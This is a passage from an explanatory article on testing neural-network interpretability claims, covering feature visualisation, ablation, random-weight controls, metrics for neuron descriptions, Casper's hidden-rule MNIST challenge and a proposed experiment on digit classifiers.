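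1. They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. They fed these images and ordinary ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations at 138 layers and sublayers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.
3. For a pair of images, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists of activations at each layer. This measure compares only the order of the activations: 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
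4. They averaged the results for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (s_same), two photographs of different classes (s_diff), and a photograph and an optimised image of the same class (s_opt).

A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample of the pairs. They then rescaled the result for each layer:

similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

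A similarity of 1 means that optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A similarity of 0 means that optimised images resemble photographs of their class no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, correlations of 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between optimised images and photographs of their class give a similarity of 0.2.

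The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, an optimised image for "cat" would resemble photographs of cats no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same pattern. Some rise near the end is unsurprising because the search raises the class score, which depends directly on the last hidden layer.

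The result is least worrying in the early layers, because even two photographs of cats may have little in common there. It matters more in the middle layers, because *Feature Visualization* had described some of them as responding to parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would do badly in this comparison. They recomputed the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and from NINCO, which contains only classes absent from ImageNet. Photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. But these baselines compare unusual photographs with one another, and such photographs may activate similar units because they are unusual in the same way. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ordinary ones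 of the same class would have matched the original test more closely.

A class score can also rely on the same units for two images whose overall activations differ. Suppose the score depends on only ten of the 1,000 units in a layer. An optimised image could activate those ten exactly as a photograph does, yet the correlation between the two images' activations across the layer could be near zero because the other 990 differ. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which studies methods for marking the important parts of an input, treats similarity of activations and functional dependence as separate questions and tests the second with an intervention. The Inception-V1 result shows that optimised images put much of the network in an unusual state, but it is weaker evidence that the class score relies on different units.

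People can also design a network to produce misleading optimised images while behaving normally on real ones, but nobody had tampered with the network in this comparison.

### Images that do better in the comparison

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the comparison with Pearson correlation, and ordinary optimised images again do badly. Its own method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for

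x* = argmax h(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where a(x) lists the activations of an earlier layer. The penalty keeps the network's response close to its response to the photograph. With a moderate λ, the finished images matched photographs of the class even better than those photographs matched each other.

An image that exaggerates what a class has in common can score higher than a typical member of the class, because an average correlates more strongly with the members than they do with one another. If many lists of activations have a correlation of 0.25 with one another, their average has a correlation of about 0.5 with each of them. Part of the high score also results from the penalty itself, although the penalty applies to one layer and the score covers all of them. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse scores in later ones.

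A good score doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. When the method raised the "school bus" score of a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed greatly, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original. Geirhos and colleagues add that the optimised image for a unit that responds only to grass might show a cow on grass, which would do well in the comparison but still suggest the wrong feature.

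*VITAL* is designed to produce images whose activations match those of real images. In its two-dimensional map of the last hidden layer for five dog breeds, these images fell inside the correct clusters of photographs. Images made with the frequency-based method from *Feature Visualization* gathered at one point, away from all the photographs. This seems to conflict with the convergence in Inception-V1's late layers, but such maps distort distances, so the conflict may not be real.

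Even a perfect image prior wouldn't make the highest-scoring image typical. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this mismatch among the biases of activation maximisation. For example, if an image consists of 784 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is zero everywhere, but nearly every sampled image has a norm close to 28. Collecting real images above some activation threshold has a different bias. If high activations are rare, many of the collected images have activations just above the threshold, and a small change to it can substantially change which images are collected.

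### What can a maximum tell us about other inputs?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an optimised image could, in principle, guarantee about a unit's activation on other inputs. Let f be the unit's activation, where every pixel and f itself lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a perfect search finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min. We then choose a rule that uses both inputs and both activations to predict f for every possible input, and we judge the rule by its largest error.

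A rule that ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never off by more than half the range. The images are useful in this sense only if they let us guarantee a smaller maximum error.

Take two functions of one pixel:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a search can return the same maximum and minimum, at the same inputs, for both. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any prediction at that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, which is no better than the midpoint rule. We can't even tell from the search results whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Both functions have flat stretches, so their extreme points aren't unique, but adding a tiny slope makes them unique and hardly changes the argument.

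The same construction works for any pair of extremes. Both functions are small ReLU networks, so knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help.

| What we know about f | What the extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| nothing, or only that it is a neural network | nothing better than the midpoint |
| it is made of linear pieces, or never decreases | nothing better than the midpoint |
| it is a network that minimises average error on some unspecified data | nothing better than the midpoint |
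| it is convex | no error below a quarter of the range |
| it changes by at most L per unit of distance | something useful only if L is small |
| it is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | exact prediction in some cases only |
| it is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | exact prediction |
| it is constant | exact prediction |

The result for several pixels may look odd, since a first-layer unit's optimised image is its weight image. The difference is the constraint. With pixels limited to the range from 0 to 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. If we fix the norm at ρ instead and let pixels be negative, we can recover the weights and bias of a first-layer unit exactly from the extremes of its weighted sum:

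w = (f_max − f_min) x* / (2ρ²)

b = (f_max + f_min) / 2

Even when the norm is fixed, the maximum activation and best image don't determine how deeper units respond to other inputs. The two four-pixel units discussed earlier, u and u′, have the same maximum and minimum activation at norm 2 and the same best image, but respond differently to a single lit pair.

The real images that activate a unit most have the same problem, because two functions can share their five highest points and differ nearby. But the theorem is about a rule's worst error on any possible input. A rule that was right about every digit but wrong about television static would fail by that standard, though it might be all that someone studying a digit classifier needs.

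### How much of this applies to a trained ReLU MLP?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that optimised images are best for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, not for confirming them. Later work mostly agrees. *Sparks of Explainability* says the images have a poor record partly because they are unrealistic and people use them alone, and it recommends combining them with other methods. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* obtains recognisable faces but warns against inferring what a brain area encodes from such extreme inputs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats the description of a unit as a hypothesis and tests it by constructing matching inputs and checking how the unit's activation changes.

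This is a sensible way to use the images, and it protects against believing a wrong description. In the one-input network, measuring u on a few training inputs would refute the claim that u detects large inputs. These measurements are necessary because x = 3 gives no indication that u responds more strongly to small inputs in the training data. With a deep MLP, there may be no hypothesis to test, because a speckled image often doesn't suggest one.

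Another reply is that trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their theorem covers only the worst case and leave open how often training on real data produces it. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but their proof for trained networks chooses the data to suit the counterexample, while someone studying an MNIST classifier knows what data it was trained on. People also beat chance in the prediction experiments, so trained units can't all be worst cases. Geirhos and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to tell in advance which units an observer will be right about.

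They found what they call preliminary evidence that units tend to be easier for people to interpret when their gradients turn less at the start of the search. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most, ran the search for 512 steps and measured how far the gradient turned between steps. The rank correlation between early turning and interpretability was −0.36. The link was weaker over the whole search, and the distance of the search path from a straight line had no significant link with interpretability.

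For a ReLU MLP, we can be more exact, because the unit's weighted sum is linear inside each region. If the optimised image x* lies inside a region with template t, then every input x in the same region satisfies

u(x) = u(x*) + t·(x − x*)

The optimised image, its weighted sum and the template together predict the response to any digit that activates exactly the same lower units. The prediction may still be good if a few units differ but are close to their thresholds. But a speckled image and a real digit may differ in many units. Counting these differences would be the natural MLP version of the Inception-V1 comparison and would show how far the formula applies to ordinary digits.

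Geirhos and colleagues suggest building more structure into networks so that guarantees become possible. Bilinear networks are one example, since their weights give an exact list of patterns for each digit's score. But the guarantee comes from the whole list, not from the best image. For example, the scores

(v₁·x)² − (v₃·x)²

(v₁·x)² + 0.9(v₂·x)² − (v₃·x)²

have the same highest and lowest images at any fixed norm if the three patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) acknowledges that the method requires a change of architecture, but reports that language models can switch to bilinear units through further training. Someone who did this to a ReLU MLP would still have to show that the converted network computes its answers in the same way as the original.

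Other changes target behaviour far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that receives most of the probability there. This limits the probabilities of the ordinary classes but not the activations of hidden units.

Limiting how fast a unit's activation can change would make its optimised image more informative, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the activation is 10 at the optimised image and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. It is then at least 5 for every image within a distance of 2.5 of the optimised one. If the optimised image and another image within that distance both have a norm of 9, roughly that of an MNIST digit, the angle between them is at most about 16 degrees. A speckled image is unlikely to be that close to any real digit.

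## How can a claim about what a unit detects be tested?

A claim about a unit is worth testing only if some possible result would show it is wrong. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that research on neural networks often fails this requirement, because a striking picture gives a strong feeling of understanding whether or not the picture is accurate. Like Geirhos and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos accept pictures as a source of hypotheses.

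They also show how to turn a vague hypothesis into a strong one in stages. Here is the same exercise for a digit classifier with a unit whose optimised image looks like a loop:

- "The unit is fundamental to recognising loops." No result could refute this, because "fundamental" could mean almost anything.
- "Some digits with loops activate the unit." This could be false, but in a network with many units, some will pass by chance.
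- "Removing the unit lowers accuracy." This is a causal claim, but it may be true of nearly every unit.
- "Removing the unit lowers accuracy on digits with loops, and does more damage than removing a loop direction spread over many units." This names a rival explanation and the result that would favour it.

According to Leavitt and Morcos, pictures of units encourage three assumptions: that the picture represents how the unit behaves, that the unit has a clearly defined role in the network, and that the unit is typical of the network. Researchers can test the first assumption by measuring the unit's responses and the second by removing the unit. To test the third, they have to study a random sample of units.

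*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a claim about a fault inside a network is falsifiable only if it refers to a stable unit, changing that unit has predictable effects, and the criteria for success and failure are clear. A unit in an MLP is stable only until someone retrains the network.

### Measuring responses across the whole range

In a response test, we predict a unit's activation on images that were not used to form the hypothesis. With small digits, we can draw matched pairs of images. If a unit detects loops, a closed ring should activate it much more than the same ring with a three-pixel gap. A unit that just responds to ink in that area would respond almost equally to both. Erhan and colleagues checked each optimised image against all the other units, but this could not have revealed the difference because they used only optimised images.

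The most thorough published example concerns a convolutional network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten units in a middle layer of InceptionV1 and separated four claims about them:

- Causality: the units respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that often occurs with curves.
- Generality: they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
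- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover every orientation.

The optimised images for these units always showed curves, even when the search rewarded variety. Cammarata and colleagues count this as evidence that curves cause the units to fire, but they acknowledge that a unit might behave quite differently at weaker activations. So for one of the units, Cammarata sampled more than 800 images from every part of its activation range and sorted them by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The groups fell into clearly different parts of the activation range.

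Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that activated the unit. Maps of what contributed to the activation revealed faint curves in many of these images, and the paper suggests that the unit detects curves better than a person does. That may be true, but the same reasoning could explain away almost any counterexample. A safer test would be to mix in maps from other units and have a second person label them all without knowing the hypothesis.

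Strong activations were also very rare. The unit was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly, so a simple count of images would be dominated by weak responses. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation level by its size:

contribution of level a = a × (probability of a)

For example, if a unit outputs 1 for 9% of images and 60 for 0.2%, the weak responses contribute 0.09 to its average output and the strong ones 0.12. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the tested unit's output. The remainder may include labelling errors and misfires, but the 55% figure alone does not rule out a substantial second function.

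For a more controlled test, Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of varying orientation and radius. The best ones raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Filling the shapes in or changing their colour made little difference. To test whether the unit responds to any shape with the right orientation, they drew angles and gradually rounded them. The strongest activation increased as the shapes became rounder.

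In the same drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" therefore describes the unit's average behaviour well, but it does not reliably predict the exact response to a particular curve.

Cammarata and colleagues expected the investigation to take a week, but it took months. They think a quick look at optimised images and real examples usually reveals a unit's main function, but the experiments in which people tried to predict activations are less encouraging.

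A related way to test an explanation is to build the mechanism it describes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how earlier layers produce the curve units, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. The handmade units responded approximately as the trained ones do over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but it doesn't show what later layers do with the result.

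### Removing a unit

In an MLP with one hidden layer, we can calculate exactly what a unit contributes to an answer. If its activation is a, and its outgoing weights to the scores for 7 and 1 are p₇ and p₁, removing it changes the gap between the two scores by

−a(p₇ − p₁)

With a = 2, p₇ = 0.5 and p₁ = −1.5, the gap shrinks by 4. Deeper networks have nonlinearities between the unit and the output, so researchers usually remove the unit and run the network again.

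In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed first-layer units one at a time from an MLP trained on MNIST by setting all of each unit's incoming weights to zero. The MLP had hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units, no biases, and an accuracy of 94.6%.

| Unit removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fall by more than 80 points |
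| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improves by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly some forms of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | hardly any |

Removal tests show where the network depends on a unit, but establishing what the unit detects also requires response tests. Unit 19, for example, must be active on the 1s that its removal affects, because removing an inactive unit changes nothing. But it may be just as active on other digits that the network can recognise without it, so the removal test alone doesn't show that it is a detector of 1s.

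A small effect from removing a unit is also ambiguous. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the separate removals, which suggests that units can compensate for each other. For example, if two units both output 1 for a certain stroke and a later unit needs a total of at least 1, the later unit still responds when either is removed, but not when both are. Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar case in a language network, where removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

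A large effect can also mislead, because zero may be an unusual value for the unit. If a unit outputs 5.0 for every 3 and 4.9 for everything else, its output barely changes with the digit. Setting it to zero could still cause many errors, because later layers were trained with values near 5. One can instead substitute the unit's value on another image, which keeps the activation in its normal range.

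Removing a unit, even carefully, tests only its role in the finished network. Leavitt and Morcos point out that all the other weights were trained with the unit present, so removing it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. In earlier work, they trained networks with a penalty on units that respond to only some classes. The networks largely worked without such units, and some performed better.

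### Untrained networks as a control

A method can produce convincing results that have little to do with what a network learned. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study of gradient maps in which several methods gave nearly identical maps after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked sensible because people also find edges important.

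Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- models with random weights, some with the same mean and variance as the trained weights and some as they were before training
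- a model with random weights that kept the trained word representations
- a trained model that received fresh random numbers in place of each word, as a control that should fail

Sparse autoencoders were trained for each version, and 100 of the learned directions were sampled from each. A language model described each direction using examples of text that activated it. In a separate prompt, a language model was given the description and had to identify the passages in which the activating words were correctly marked.

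In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control that received random numbers scored near chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that training created the feature. The scores for trained and random weights differed more clearly in the smallest models.

The descriptions need not be wrong, however. A direction in a random network may really respond to one particular word, because random weights can preserve patterns that already exist in the text. Heap and colleagues looked for a difference of this kind by measuring how each direction's activation was distributed over words:

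entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p)

where p is the share of activation that falls on each word. A direction that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so the later layers of trained models seem to contain features that are less tied to single words.

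As a control, one can run the whole procedure on several MLPs with random weights and count the "loop detectors" it finds, which takes little compute for a digit classifier. If it finds as many as in the trained network, the result is no evidence that training produced them. If it finds fewer, training made a difference, though the label "loop" may still be wrong.

### Does the score punish a wrong description?

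A test also needs a measure that scores the correct description higher than a similar but incorrect one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active for pets. Among six images, the unit is active for the two dogs and the cat but not for the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

| Description | Active images that fit the description | Fitting images that activate the unit | Overlap |
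|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do either. "Pet" is the single best description only by this measure. Showing people the images that most activate a unit and asking whether a description fits them is equivalent to using the first column of numbers, where "animal" scores as high as "pet".

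Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for measures that score how well a description fits a unit. The missing-labels check makes a correct description too narrow by randomly dropping half of the images counted as fitting it. The extra-labels check makes the description too broad by adding randomly chosen images until twice as many count as fitting. A good measure should give both altered versions a lower score than the original. To pass, a measure had to do this for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations of ideal units.

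Of 18 measures, five passed: overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Rare features caused most of the failures. Suppose a unit is active for 10 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 10 plus 10 others. The description's accuracy is 99.9%, because it correctly excludes nearly all the inactive images, but its overlap with the unit's activity is only 0.5.

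The choice of images also matters. Correlation passed when the images were a random sample, but failed when half of them were drawn from those that activated the unit most strongly. With the second set, the extra-labels check lowered the score for only about 60% of real units, compared with nearly 100% for the random sample.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider Zimmermann and colleagues' two-photograph task similar to a measure that also fails the extra-labels check. Results from such tasks are therefore better evidence for a broad description of a unit than for a precise one.

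A second test used units with known meanings, mostly the class units of classifiers, to check which measures ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1. The share of active images that fit the description (the first column of the table) scored only 0.67. But even a perfect correlation can't distinguish a cause from something that always accompanies it, so the dataset needs drawn or altered images in which one appears without the other.

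### A classifier with a hidden rule

The most convincing test of a method is whether it can recover something its user doesn't know. In 2023 Stephen Casper trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images, with labels set by a secret rule instead of the usual ten digit labels, and challenged others to find the rule. The network labeled 95.6% of new images correctly. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the rule compared each image with one picture of a 1. Images very close to that picture or very far from it were labeled 1, and those at a medium distance were labeled 0.

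Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describe how they found it:

1. They recorded the activations of a layer of 200 units and plotted the two main directions of variation. The images formed a V. Those labelled 0 were at its corner, and those labelled 1 lay along its two arms.
2. They made optimised images for the arms and other directions, but the results were unclear.
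3. They made optimised images for all 200 single units. Many looked like a 1 or like a 1 with its bright and dark areas swapped, and the same units contributed most to the two arms.
4. They put Casper's published hint, a picture of a 1, through the network. It landed at the far end of one arm.
5. The most extreme real image on the other arm was a 0, which didn't help. The optimised images suggested trying the negative of the 1, and it matched that arm's direction perfectly.
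6. They tried several formulas for similarity until one separated the labels cleanly.

If t is the target picture, with pixels from 0 to 1, their formula for an image x is

s = x·(t − ½)

The network's label is 0 when s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise. This agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

The formula looks different from Casper's rule, which used the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. But if every pixel of t is either 0 or 1, and x uses the same scale,

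sum of |x − t| = (sum of t) − 2s

so the two are equivalent, apart from the few grey pixels at the edges of the stroke. It also explains the puzzling 0. The quantity s is half of the ink on the target's stroke minus half of the ink off it. A digit doesn't have to look like a negative 1 to get a very low s. It only needs a lot of ink away from the stroke, as a large 0 has.

The optimised images suggested the inverted 1, which none of the real images had revealed, but they didn't show the formula, the thresholds or the fact that both extremes share a label. The hint also made the task easier. Casper regrets publishing it because one person found the rule just by experimenting with the network's outputs, but Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

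Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested their explanation, which divided the layer into 48 detectors of the 1, 31 detectors of its negative and 121 useless units. They first set the detectors to zero, but this gave misleading results. The negative-1 detectors normally contributed a negative amount when they found nothing, so zeroing them pushed almost every image towards the label 1. They instead replaced each activation with the unit's lowest value on the dataset. For images similar to the negative 1, removing its detectors in this way reduced performance to chance, while removing the detectors of the 1 had barely any effect. The reverse was true for images similar to the 1.

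The strictest test replaced the activations of all 200 units at once. Each useless unit received its activation from a random image. Each detector that should be active received its activation from an image with a similar s, and each detector that should be inactive received its activation from any other image where it should be inactive. If the explanation were complete, these replacements would not change the network's labels. The network kept 93% to 94% of them, so the explanation covers most, but not all, of its behaviour.

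Pearce and colleagues recovered the rule in another way. Their method doesn't work on Casper's network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same kind of task and decomposed the difference between its two output scores into eigenvectors. One large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector showed the target. A single pattern is enough because the rule found by Heimersheim and Hobbhahn is itself a quadratic condition. The label is 1 when

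(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

The constants also suggest why this network benefited from biases, which Pearce and colleagues' other models did not use. Smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

Pearce and colleagues did the decomposition without a hint or any images. However, they already knew the answer and studied a different network, so their result supports the method but does not confirm how Casper's network works.

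Knowing the rule that generated the labels may not reveal what a network computes. Casper's second challenge used a small transformer that classified pairs of numbers. In their follow-up, also called *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network assigned its labels but argued that it had never learned the original rule. Casper accepted the solution and concluded that the network seemed to fill in answers from nearby examples.

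Another way to create ground truth is to plant a feature in a network and see whether people can find it. Casper describes a test in which people looked at visualisations of an image classifier and chose the planted feature from eight options. The best result was 49%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries to a later competition on the same problem, one of which set a new record. Planted features may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, though.

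### A plan for testing one claim about digits

The forum reader mentioned earlier suggested that a digit classifier uses how far strokes reach from the centre, a cue that exists because MNIST centres each digit on its centre of mass. The following plan for testing this suggestion in an ordinary ReLU MLP has not been carried out.

Stated precisely, the claim is that some hidden units respond to ink more than a certain distance below the centre, whatever digit it belongs to, and that the network uses these units to tell digits apart. The class scores alone wouldn't be enough to test this, because a network could be sensitive to low ink without having a unit that detects it. For example, a network might only compare each image with one template for 1 and one for 7. The middle of the vertical stroke would add to both scores, and these contributions would largely cancel when the scores are compared,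 while the low end would add only to the score for 7.

At least three rival explanations are possible for a unit that responds to low ink. The unit may match a whole 7, consistent with the templates Anthropic's researchers found. It may detect a vertical stroke at one position. Or its weights near the edge may be left over from their random starting values.

#### Shifted digits

In the earlier example of idealised digits, a 1 ended 10 pixels below the centre and a 7 ended 13.3 pixels below it. Suppose a unit responds to ink more than 12 pixels below the centre. The hypotheses then make different predictions:

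| Hypothesis | A 1 moves down, one pixel at a time | A 7 moves three pixels sideways | A short dash appears below a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | switches on after about two pixels | hardly changes | switches on |
| Template of a 7 | stays weak | falls sharply | hardly changes |
| Vertical stroke | rises gradually | falls sharply | depends on the dash's position and direction |
| Leftover weights | differs at random between networks | differs at random | differs at random |

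If the reach hypothesis is right, the unit's response should depend on the position of the lowest ink, with about the same threshold for every digit. The experimenter should choose candidate units using one half of the test digits and measure them using the other half. The dash should cover only pixels that real digits use, because the network learned nothing about the others.

#### Digits centred by their outlines

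The next step is to retrain the network on digits centred by their bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains the digit. LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* reports that each digit was scaled to fit a 20×20 box without changing its proportions. Digits taller than they are wide therefore fill the same 20 rows once their boxes are centred. The position of the lowest ink no longer separates a 1 from a 7, but their widths still differ. So units that detect how far down a digit reaches should largely disappear, while units that detect how far it reaches sideways should remain.

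The bottom four rows are now black in every image, so the response to a dash there would reflect leftover starting weights. For these networks, the dash has to go in the lowest rows that the digits use. A change in accuracy also wouldn't distinguish the hypotheses, because bounding-box centring lowers the error of some methods, particularly those based on templates, as LeCun notes.

#### Use and depth

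To test whether the network uses the candidate units, the experimenter can replace their activations with those from another image. If the lowest ink is at the same height in both images, the network's answer should rarely change. If the heights differ, the network should start to confuse 1 and 7.

Repeating this in networks with one, two, three and five hidden layers would test the forum reader's guess that shallow networks have to rely on simple cues. If the guess is right, the confusion should become rarer with depth. The layers should have the same width and the networks similar accuracy, because otherwise any difference might only reflect how well each network learned the task.

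#### What would refute the claim

With ten networks per condition, the following criteria might be reasonable. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the experimenter has to fix them before seeing any results.

- The claim that units detect reach fails if fewer than eight of the ten standard networks contain a unit that passes all three response tests, or if untrained networks contain just as many.
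- The claim that the network uses these units fails if replacing their activations causes no more confusion between 1 and 7 than replacing those of equally many random units.
- The explanation through centring fails if networks trained on box-centred digits have more than half as many units for downward reach as the standard ones.
- The guess about depth fails if the networks with five hidden layers confuse 1 and 7 as often as those with one.

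If no single unit passes, the cue could still be spread across a whole layer, so the plan should include a test of that possibility from the start. The experimenter uses half of the digits to fit the direction in the layer's activations that best predicts the height of the lowest ink, then tests that direction on the other half with the same shifts, replacements and criteria as for single units.
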